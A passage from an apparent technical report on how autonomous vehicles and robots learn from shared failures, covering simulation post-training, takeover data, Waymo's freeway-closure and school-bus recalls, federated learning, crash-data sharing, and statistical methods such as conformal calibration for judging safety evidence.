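| Rare cut-ins (643 cases) | Time-to-collision events | −13.4% |
| Common driving (10,986 cases) | Collisions with moving objects | −13.2% |
| Common driving (10,986 cases) | Collisions with stationary objects | −20.0% |

These reductions were all measured in simulation. The largest, 45.5%, is hard to interpret without the collision counts, since a drop from 11 collisions to 6 would give the same figure as a drop from 110 to 60. Pedestrians and cyclists benefited less than cars in the cut-in test. This may be because the traffic model reproduces their behaviour less faithfully, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

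Common driving improved as well, which is encouraging because the seesaw problem would have made it worse. However, the team did only one round of post-training, and an engineer who wants to keep removing faults as they appear would need many. In the smaller nuPlan system, several rounds tended to make the policy unstable, perhaps because the network was too small to learn the corrections without losing older skills.

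The researchers drove about 200 kilometres on real roads in Shanghai. The improved system needed no intervention, while the original needed one, when it accelerated as a car began to merge in front of it. This comparison is far too small to show a difference. A system that needs an intervention every 200 kilometres on average has a 37% chance of driving 200 kilometres without one.

World Engine can only recreate kinds of danger that some car has already recorded, and its images get worse as the simulated car moves away from the original path. This makes crashes harder to study, because they often begin with such a departure.

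A video model can alter a recorded scene more freely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* took 158 ordinary scenes and used the neutral model to steer another road user into the car's path. Generated vehicles closely followed the prescribed sideways movement, but pedestrians moved only about 84% as far as prescribed, which could turn an intended hit into a near miss.

### Learning from takeovers

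When a safety driver takes the wheel, the log records both the situation the software got into and how the driver responded. Logs of ordinary human driving lack this combination because careful drivers rarely get into the same kind of trouble as the software. Levine and colleagues' comparison showed that expert corrections in the states a learner actually reaches keep its errors from accumulating. Every takeover supplies such a correction, usually without a crash. The survey on post-training cites work that uses takeover data to improve vision-language-action models for driving.

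Training can make the human's path more likely and the software's rejected plan less likely, with ordinary driving mixed in to preserve the rest of the policy. But a takeover doesn't prove that the software was about to fail. The driver may have been nervous or impatient, and the log doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. If engineers label every takeover as a failure, the car also learns from the safety driver's false alarms. Engineers can check some cases by simulating the same seconds without the takeover, as long as the simulated traffic behaves realistically.

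The takeover is also a poor marker of when the mistake happened. If the driver reacts 1.5 seconds late at 15 metres per second, the car has already covered 22 metres. A policy that copies the driver from that point learns an emergency manoeuvre instead of learning to slow down gently 22 metres earlier.

Nearly all takeovers also end safely, so a world model trained on them without any crashes would have the same survivorship bias as Vista and GEM.

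### Where human crashes mislead a machine

How well data from human crashes transfers to self-driving cars depends on what the model learns from it. If it learns how vehicles move when their paths meet, the reason for the crash hardly matters. A van that crosses too close to a car will hit it whether the van's driver was drunk or asleep, or the van was driving itself. This may be why dashcam footage of accidents worked well for the neutral world model, which learns the consequences of actions, while a separate formula chooses which action to take.

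Human crashes are a worse guide to which situations a machine should avoid. In the lorry example, the distracted driver crashes from a position that a computer can escape by braking gently. A critic trained on distracted drivers would rate that position as dangerous, as would the critic trained on reckless drivers. A car that relied on this rating would keep larger gaps than it needs, which would encourage other drivers to cut in. Li, Cao and colleagues add that people in emergencies may brake, swerve or freeze, and that records seldom capture the attention and reaction time behind these responses. Without that information, an engineer can't tell which crashes a driver with faster reactions would have avoided.

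Official crash statistics can't fill this gap because police reports miss 30% to 40% of minor crashes and rarely describe the last few seconds before a crash in detail. Studies that equip ordinary cars with sensors record those seconds but capture few crashes. The largest one that Li, Cao and colleagues list followed 3,100 American drivers for 33 million miles and recorded between 1,000 and 2,000 crashes, most of them minor.

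Records of human crashes also leave out failures that are peculiar to software. In the Mcity tests of Autoware.Universe, the car repeatedly crashed at a small roundabout. Another vehicle would edge slightly into its way while entering, and the car would adjust its path a little but wouldn't yield, because it had the right of way. Many human drivers would have slowed down and let the other vehicle in even with the right of way, so engineers could have studied many human crashes without discovering this fault in their software.

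## Sharing failures across a fleet and between companies

A fault like the one at the Mcity roundabout appears only in records of the software that has it, and most of those records belong to the company that runs the cars. Because all its cars use the same software, the company can learn from one car's mistake and change how the whole fleet drives. Other companies usually learn little or nothing from the mistake.

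### From one car's mistake to a new release

A failure has to be detected before it can be shared. A car's motion sensors make a collision easy to detect, but they register nothing unusual when a robotaxi drives smoothly past a closure sign on a freeway ramp. Software that failed to recognise the closure can't be relied on to report it, so detection may depend on a remote operator, a complaint, the police or a separate program that reviews the logs.

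The car then uploads its sensor data from around the event. Engineers compare it with similar cases to see whether the problem is one odd ramp or a general weakness. They rebuild the scene in simulation, vary it by moving the signs or adding rain, and train the software on the variations. Before the new version goes out to the fleet, they also have to test it on situations the old one handled well, because of the seesaw problem.

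Waymo describes a similar cycle in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a post on its website. An automated critic flags poor driving in the fleet's logs, the company generates better behaviour as training data, and it tests the result in simulation before release. This is a general description and doesn't follow a particular fault through the steps. Recall filings have the opposite weakness, with exact dates and events but little about the engineering. (In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, or NHTSA, even if the remedy is only new software.)

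NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) is Waymo's filing about cars that drove into freeway construction zones. A safety committee reviewed six events from Phoenix together in April and seven from the San Francisco Bay Area in May. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, and every driverless car had it by 29 June. The new version was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow down when the car might be in one. Waymo doesn't mention simulation, retraining or tests for new faults in the filing, so we can't tell whether the software learned from the recorded events or an engineer wrote a new rule by hand.

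NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* provides some evidence on detection. In it, Waymo reports that its field monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The best public evidence on rebuilding scenes and retraining is still World Engine's test with Huawei's driving system, which was a single round of post-training.

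A company can also protect its fleet before it has a remedy. On 20 April 2026 a Waymo car came to a flooded road, and the company changed how its cars operated that same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 driving systems. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) describes the changes as interim limits based on maps and weather, with the final remedy still to come three weeks later. These limits keep cars away from places that might be flooded, but don't make the cars any better at judging water. Many of those places will be dry, so the limits also cause more false alarms.

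### Sending records or sending model updates

All of this assumes that the raw records reach the company. In *federated learning*, the records stay in the vehicles. Each car trains its own copy of a model on its own data and sends back only the changed weights, which a central server averages:

$$w = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

Here $w_k$ stands for the weights from car $k$, $n_k$ is the number of examples that car trained on, and $n$ is the total for all $K$ cars. The server sends the average $w$ back to every car, and the process repeats.

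Federated learning keeps video of passengers and passers-by in the car and sends less data over the mobile network. It suits common events, such as how drivers in a city merge, because thousands of cars push the weights in the same direction. Rare failures are harder to learn this way. Suppose only one car in a fleet of 4,000 has recorded a hazard, and training on it moves one weight by 1. If the other cars have the same amount of data and don't change that weight, the average moves by only 0.00025. With pooled records, an engineer can repeat the rare example in training, just as turns were repeated to train the neutral world model. A federated server could give the one car more influence, but it would first have to identify which car had recorded something important.

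A bigger problem is that a car can train on a failure only if something has labelled it as one. The car that drove smoothly into the closed lane may train on that drive as a good example. Nobody at the company can see the images, so engineers can't correct the label, rebuild the scene in simulation or relabel it under a stricter definition of failure. The privacy protection is also incomplete, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training images from a model's updates.

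An operator like Waymo, which owns all its cars, therefore seems better off pooling raw records to learn from failures. Federated learning looks more attractive when the cars belong to private owners or when several companies want to train a model together. But all participants then need the same network, and updates from very different vehicles may cancel each other out, as Abe and colleagues found with walking robots.

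Even with all the records in one place, people have time to look at only some of them. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem with robots that share one policy and call on a small group of human supervisors when they need help. The supervisors' corrections train the policy for every robot. The paper tested several rules for deciding which robot gets help first, using 100 simulated robots and, in a block-pushing task, four real arms with two remote supervisors. In the best case, the paper's own rule earned 8.8 times as much reward per unit of human effort as the alternatives, which suggests that a fleet's progress depends a good deal on which failures people attend to.

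### The same fault in every car

Cars that share a policy also share its faults. Suppose 20 cars pass a confusingly marked road closure each night, and each has an average 5% chance of driving into it. If the drivers are 20 people who make mistakes independently, seven or more will drive in on about one night in 30,000. If the cars run the same software and encounter the same cones, all 20 might drive in on one night and none on the next 19. The average is still 5%, but the workers behind the cones are in much more danger on that one night.

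Real cars differ in their lane, speed and surrounding traffic, so their faults coincide less exactly. Still, Waymo's seven Bay Area events all happened on 18 May, and five of the six in Phoenix happened on 19 April.

The fault remains in every car until the company restricts or updates the fleet. The last car received its update 42 days after the Bay Area events. In that time, a fleet of 4,000 cars that encounters a hazard every 18 days would encounter it about two more times, and a fleet of 20,000 would encounter it about 11 times. The larger fleet collects examples sooner, but it also makes more mistakes before the update arrives, unless the company keeps the cars away from the hazard.

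An update can also spread a fault. In the school bus filing, the defective software starts with the release of 20 August 2025 and ends before the release of 5 November. The car that drove on too early was running in that period, on 22 September. The August release seems to have introduced the fault, or at least made it worse, across the 3,067 recalled driving systems.

The remedy may not have worked either. NHTSA opened an inquiry into it in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the recorded incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools documented six. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.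 A recall counts as complete once the cars have the new software, whether or not they have stopped making the mistake.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

The freeway case is the best documented example of a fleet operator trying to correct one kind of failure several times.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six events in which cars pass ramp closure signs and enter construction zones in Phoenix |
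| 20 April | Waymo's safety committee starts its review, which leads to temporary limits on freeway driving |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | The committee meets again and restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
| 16 to 29 June | All driverless cars receive new software, and freeway driving resumes from 25 June |
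| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two further recalls |

The account of events up to June comes from Waymo's filing. For the autumn incidents, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) relies on the later recall papers, which cover 4,488 vehicles.

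The cars made slightly different mistakes each time. In Phoenix they failed to recognise signs at the ramps of closures that road authorities had planned in advance. Waymo lifted its first restrictions after improving how the cars identified and responded to closures. The Bay Area cars then entered closures from the neighbouring lane by driving between the cones. Similarly, a robot that has learned to avoid the north side of a stairwell can still fall from the south side.

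Waymo says the Bay Area events may have happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. In the second case, avoiding one danger led the cars into another. A safety critic trained separately on each hazard could have the same weakness, because a manoeuvre with a low risk of hitting the car ahead could still take the car towards road workers.

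California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) based its November order on two incidents. In the first, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In the second, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the incidents to 5 and 6 November, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) places both in the following week, so the exact dates are uncertain. A DMV spokesman told KQED that the incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" in response to the events of 18 May.

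Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations before they may return to California's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that the company also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets, and that it said the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. Surface-street rides continued, as did freeway tests with a trained specialist at the wheel. Those tests can still record difficult closures, with someone there to take over.

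Only one of the two recalls Waymo filed on 19 November had a remedy ready. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall concerned officers who direct traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished the update for this problem on 6 November. It had no remedy yet for closed freeway lanes, and at the end of November its cars were still staying off freeways.

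The incident counts alone don't show whether the June update prevented many further incidents or hardly any. There were 13 listed events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. But the fleet had grown, Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and nobody has published how many closures the cars passed correctly in either period. The update clearly didn't make the cars reliable enough for the regulator.

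### Why companies keep crash data to themselves

Waymo's records would help engineers at another operator whose cars have the same weakness at closed lanes, but companies rarely share such data. To find out why, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed 12 employees of self-driving car companies who work daily with records of crashes and near misses (*My Precious Crash Data*, 2025).

The interviews pointed to two barriers to sharing. First, a company's choices about what to record, how to label it and which cases to keep can reveal how its models and data systems work. Second, preparing such a dataset takes a lot of work and expertise, and the researchers found that sharing was politically difficult even between teams at the same company.

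The second barrier is that the employees saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage belonging to the company. A firm that learned something from a damaged car and months of engineering has little reason to share it with a rival. Sandhaus and colleagues conclude that the lack of an incentive matters more than the lack of suitable tools, which would explain why better data-sharing tools haven't led to much sharing.

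Twelve interviews can reveal reasons but not how common they are in the industry. Employees who handle the data may also know less than executives and lawyers about why a company refuses a particular request.

### What companies have to report

Under a standing order last amended in 2025, NHTSA requires companies to report crashes of cars with automated driving systems, the most serious within five days and most others monthly. The order doesn't cover near misses, so the 11 closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026, which caused no collisions, would not appear in these reports. The public learned about them from the DMV's order, a video of the police incident and the recall.

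The published reports also contain too little detail to serve as failure records. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces one about a Waymo car in Redwood City, California, in May 2026. It includes the time of day, a speed of 23 miles per hour and a short description of how a passenger car in a queue of traffic became involved in the collision, but the exact day and the street names are blacked out. A safety critic would need the positions and speeds of both cars, and the commands to the wheels and brakes, recorded several times a second before the impact.

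California requires a separate collision form. The California DMV published a redacted copy of one that Waymo filed. It has fields for number plates, insurance policies and the owners of damaged property, details that help to settle a claim but are of no use for training. Sandhaus and colleagues add that the event recorders required in new European vehicles with higher levels of automation don't capture a crash's location, trajectory or context in detail.

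California's 2026 rule update will bring "broader data reporting", according to a statement in Sierra Daily News. More reports would help regulators find patterns, but they would also need to contain movement data to help another company's software learn.

Even a report with little detail has some use. An engineer could use the description from Redwood City to decide which situation to stage in simulation, much as PROCO starts from a written description of danger. The engineer would have to guess the speeds and distances, but could cover the likely range with many variations. Nobody could tell from the text, though, what the Waymo software did wrong.

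### Sharing the situation without the software

Sandhaus and colleagues propose that companies make descriptions of dangerous road situations public, while the models that handle those situations may stay private. The descriptions could go on a shared virtual platform, where others could test their own software. For the closure near Burlingame, the description might include the layout of the cones, the position of the work vehicles and the movements of surrounding traffic.

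This would answer much of the competitive objection, and it would also give rivals something they can use. A rival's cars have different sensors and networks, so Waymo's weights would be useless to them and its raw sensor data hard to use, but the layout of the cones is the same for everyone. Each company would still have to test whether its own software fails there, because a scene that defeats one system may be easy for another.

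The description also costs money to prepare, and a company that contributes 100 situations helps rivals that contribute none. The researchers therefore suggest offsetting the cost, setting common standards for assessing safety, and using universities as intermediaries that could take over some of the responsibility for sharing. They also want policymakers to design reporting duties that balance public safety against competition. Requiring every operator to report would deal with free riders most directly, although companies might then record fewer near misses if they had to report each one.

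Privacy is a further objection, because crash videos show faces, number plates and sometimes injured people. A reconstructed scene can leave these out, but if the crash was in the news, the place and the movements may be enough to identify it and the people involved. Removing the place helps, but engineers may need details of the road to understand the danger. Most near misses are not reported in the news, so they may be easier to share than crashes.

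Several companies already receive one kind of warning without any failure data. Under California's updated rules, local emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars may not enter, and any car already inside must leave. Like Waymo's flood limits, such a zone protects cars that have learned nothing about the danger, but only if an official recognises it in time.

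## Testing whether shared failures prevent new ones

Anyone judging a system that learns from other agents' failures, such as a regulator or a robot's buyer, needs more evidence than a drop in its failure rate. The failures may only have moved to another machine, or the system may be failing less often because it attempts fewer tasks.

### Counting every failure

Suppose a source agent crashed 200 times while producing its records. A learner crashes 50 times if it learns alone and 10 times with the shared critic. A test of the learner would show an 80% reduction, but for $k$ learners the full count is

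$$\text{alone: } 50k \qquad\qquad \text{shared: } 200 + 10k.$$

With one learner, sharing leads to 210 crashes instead of 50. With five, the total is 250 either way. Sharing reduces the total only with six or more learners, and with 100 it leads to 3,800 fewer crashes.

When transfer is poor, sharing needs many more learners to break even. If the learners have a different body and the critic reduces their crashes from 50 to 40, sharing lowers the total number of failures only with at least 21 learners. That number is also 21 if the critic works as well as before but each learner needs 30 failures of its own to reset the alarm threshold.

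The count should include collisions that researchers stage for the data, but not the human crashes in dashcam videos, which would have happened anyway. Staged collisions may be less harmful than crashes in normal use. If the 200 crashes were slow bumps against foam, each a tenth as harmful, they would do as much harm as 20 ordinary crashes, and sharing them would prevent more harm than they caused even with only one learner.

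The count should also continue until the learners reach the same level of skill. A learner may crash only 10 times in its first 1,000 episodes, but if its critic blocks so many actions that it needs 5,000 episodes to master the task, it will crash about 50 times in total at that rate.

### Holding out what the claim is about

To check whether a critic protects new robots, an engineer has to test it on a robot that contributed no records, and to check whether it works on new tasks, on a task entirely absent from its training data. Randomly splitting the recorded steps into training and test data doesn't achieve this, because two camera images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical and can end up on opposite sides of the split.

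Pretrained parts can also spoil the test, as they may have done with CrossSafe's held-out robots. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), a different team from the one behind MESA, avoided this problem in a warning system for drivers. Their system relied on an existing model that predicts where other road users will move. That model had already learned from the training part of the driving data, so they set the alarm threshold on other recordings. They also took only one vehicle's path from each scene, because paths in the same scene influence each other.

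Engineers also have to choose the threshold before the test. If they try ten thresholds on the held-out robot and report the best result, they have used that robot for training. Running 500 episodes on one new robot measures its failure rate precisely but gives little evidence of how often another robot would fail.

### Reporting misses, false alarms and task success

A critic's overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested a safety filter on a robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72°C. It succeeded in all 20 trials when it had both a thermal camera and an ordinary one, but failed in 17 of 20 with only the ordinary camera, because ordinary images show the temperature poorly.

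A simple classifier correctly labelled 87% of the ordinary images as safe or unsafe, but the average of its accuracy on safe images and its accuracy on unsafe ones was only 63%. A classifier that calls everything safe would score 50% on this measure, however rare unsafe images are.

An agent can avoid crashing by standing still, so a failure rate is hard to interpret without the task success rate. One of CrossSafe's robots collided less often with the filter, but it completed its task so rarely that its collisions per success rose from about 3 to nearly 7.

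A useful control is a filter that interrupts the robot at random, as often as the critic does. Few studies include one. If random interruptions prevent as many crashes, the critic's benefit comes from slowing the robot down, not from any knowledge of danger.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a robot completes $n$ independent episodes without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

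$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 250 clean episodes, the failure rate could still be 1.2%. At that rate, a robot that does its job 100 times a day would average more than one failure a day. The 25 collision-free runs with X-Safe on a real arm are compatible with a collision rate of up to about 11%.

Testing for rare events takes far more data. To show that a car causes fewer than one event per 10 million miles, engineers need about 30 million miles without an event. A single car would take 600 years to drive that far, while a fleet of 4,000 would take about 55 days. If one event occurs, the requirement rises to about 47 million miles.

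*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives a more general version of this calculation. An engineer runs the filtered policy from $N$ fresh starting states, drawn from the conditions in which it will be used, and counts $k$ failures. The probability that a run is safe then follows a Beta distribution with parameters $N-k$ and $k+1$. With no failures, this gives the $3/n$ rule. With two failures in 250 episodes, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 2.5%. The method tests the critic and the recovery policy together, but running the test on real machines can cause real failures.

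All these bounds assume independent episodes. If a robot repeats the same route in the same room 250 times without a failure, that is much weaker evidence of safety than 250 runs without a failure in different rooms.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

*Conformal calibration* uses similar counting to choose a critic's alarm threshold. An engineer takes $m$ recorded failures that the critic didn't train on and sorts the risk estimates the critic made before each one. Suppose the engineer sets the threshold at the lowest estimate. If the next failure is of the same kind as the recorded ones, its estimate is equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ places in the order. The chance that it comes lowest, and so raises no alarm, is $1/(m+1)$. With 19 recorded failures, that is 5%.

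More generally, if the threshold is the $k$-th lowest estimate, the chance of missing the next failure is

$$\frac{k}{m+1}.$$

With 50 recorded failures, the engineer can set the alarm threshold at the second-lowest danger estimate and still miss only 3.9% of failures. This higher threshold avoids some false alarms, because a single failure whose danger was badly underestimated no longer sets it.

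The guarantee requires no assumption about the critic's quality. Luo and colleagues demonstrated this with a system that warns when a robot's grasp of an object will fail. With a proper estimate of success, the system missed 5% of the failures and raised false alarms on 11% of the good grasps. When they allowed 10% misses, false alarms fell to 4%. When they replaced the estimate with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but the system raised false alarms on 90% to 95% of the good grasps.

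A calibrated miss rate is therefore no evidence that a critic has learned anything from shared failures. The false-alarm rate is much more informative. If two critics are calibrated to miss 5% of the new robot's failures, the one with fewer false alarms has kept more useful knowledge.

Having too few failures also causes false alarms. Luo and colleagues proved that a warning rule that uses only the order of the estimates, and relies on $T$ recorded failures to guarantee a miss rate of at most $\epsilon$, has a false-alarm rate of at least $1-(1+T)\epsilon$. With nine failures and a miss-rate limit of 5%, at least half of all safe cases trigger an alarm. They found that about 30 failures are enough for good results at that limit. In their driving tests, where "unsafe" meant that another road user came too close, 50 to 70 unsafe examples kept the false-alarm rate well below 1% on one dataset.

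However, the 5% is an average over all the sets of failures that engineers might have collected. With 19 failures and the lowest estimate as the threshold, the chance that a particular threshold misses more than 5% is $0.95^{19}$, or 38%. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) reports that, in practice, its conformal predictors met the limit on average but many individual ones did not. A team needs 59 failures to be 95% sure that its own threshold meets the limit, in line with the $3/n$ rule.

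Engineers without failure records can calibrate on normal runs instead, as in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026). This controls only false alarms, as does the limit that Seo and colleagues set on unfamiliar situations.

### Why the guarantee lapses

Conformal calibration assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the recorded cases and the new one is equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. Suppose 95% of the source agent's failures had an estimated risk above 0.3, so the engineer sets the threshold there. If the critic underestimates the risk for a robot with a longer forearm, 40% of that robot's failures might fall below the threshold, rather than the 5% calculated from the source agent's failures.

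Luo and colleagues point out that their threshold depends only on the unsafe examples, so the guarantee holds even if failures are far more common in the data than in normal use. This makes it easier to use staged failures, as long as they resemble real ones.

*When Environments Shift* (2026) lists changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms as possible causes of a shift. Worn hardware and drifting sensors can cause one for a robot, and so can each change in a learner's own policy. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) therefore widens the safety margin after each policy update, in proportion to the size of the change. This preserves the safety guarantee if the engineer knows how strongly a policy change can affect the surroundings.

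Another remedy is to give more weight to recorded cases that resemble the new conditions. But the engineer then has to estimate how much more common each case is in the new conditions than in the records, which *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes is hard, particularly for complex data such as camera images.

Luo and colleagues suggest collecting new examples after a shift, since around 50 unsafe ones are enough. Collecting them does little harm if "unsafe" means a car that came too close or a dropped parcel, but can do serious harm if it means a fall down the stairs.

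### What Waymo's crash rates show

The largest body of real-world evidence comes from Waymo's robotaxis. Self-driving car companies report tiny scrapes, while people often don't report even serious crashes. This was the main difficulty for *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars from several companies and kept the 22% that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

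| City, up to the end of 2024 | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower than human drivers' (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). The human average weights Los Angeles heavily, where Waymo drove little, but weighting the cities by Waymo's mileage still gives a reduction of about 67%.

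Austin was the exception, with a slightly higher rate than that of human drivers. But that rate was based on two crashes, which are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.4 and 13 per million miles. Waymo has since reported 0.52 injury crashes per million miles over 21.1 million miles in Austin, compared with 3.25 for human drivers.

Across all its cities through June 2026, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers. For the 82% figure, the company raised the human crash rate to allow for unreported crashes. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be roughly 74%. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to judge fatal crashes separately.

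These results are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers do on surface streets in the same cities. Both analyses leave out freeways, so they don't cover the closed-lane incidents of 2026. Teoh and colleagues caution that crashing less often than humans doesn't make a system "safe", since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

### Did shared failures make the difference?

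A low crash rate doesn't show that Waymo's cars learned from each other's failures. The cars have sensors on all sides and no driver who might be drunk or looking at a phone, so they would probably crash less often than human drivers even if no car had learned from another's mistake.

A falling rate over time would be better evidence, but it could also result from new sensors, better maps or more cautious routes. In the IIHS data, Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. With only 16 crashes in the first year, chance could easily explain the drop. Waymo's own comparison mostly pools the miles from all its software versions, so nobody can use it to tell whether a particular update reduced crashes.

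To isolate the effect of shared failures, researchers need to compare two versions of the software that are identical except that one trained on shared failures and the other on the same amount of ordinary data. Otherwise, any difference could simply come from more training. This comparison is straightforward in a laboratory, but on the road a company would have to assign the versions to cars at random and run them in the same cities over the same period.

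Crashes are too rare for this test to rely on their total number. If sharing failures prevented a fifth of crashes, from a starting rate of 1.28 per million miles, each half of the fleet would have to drive about 280 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take nearly three years with a fleet of 4,000 cars, or about seven months with 20,000, and the company would have to withhold a possible safety improvement from half its cars during that time.

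A narrower test on closed freeway lanes could give an answer much sooner. Engineers could count how often each version enters a closure per 1,000 closures it meets, and how often it brakes or leaves the freeway when the road is open. They could run both versions in simulation through the same closures, rebuilt from recordings made after both had finished training. They could then test cars on real freeways, with a specialist at the wheel, to see whether the difference also appears there.
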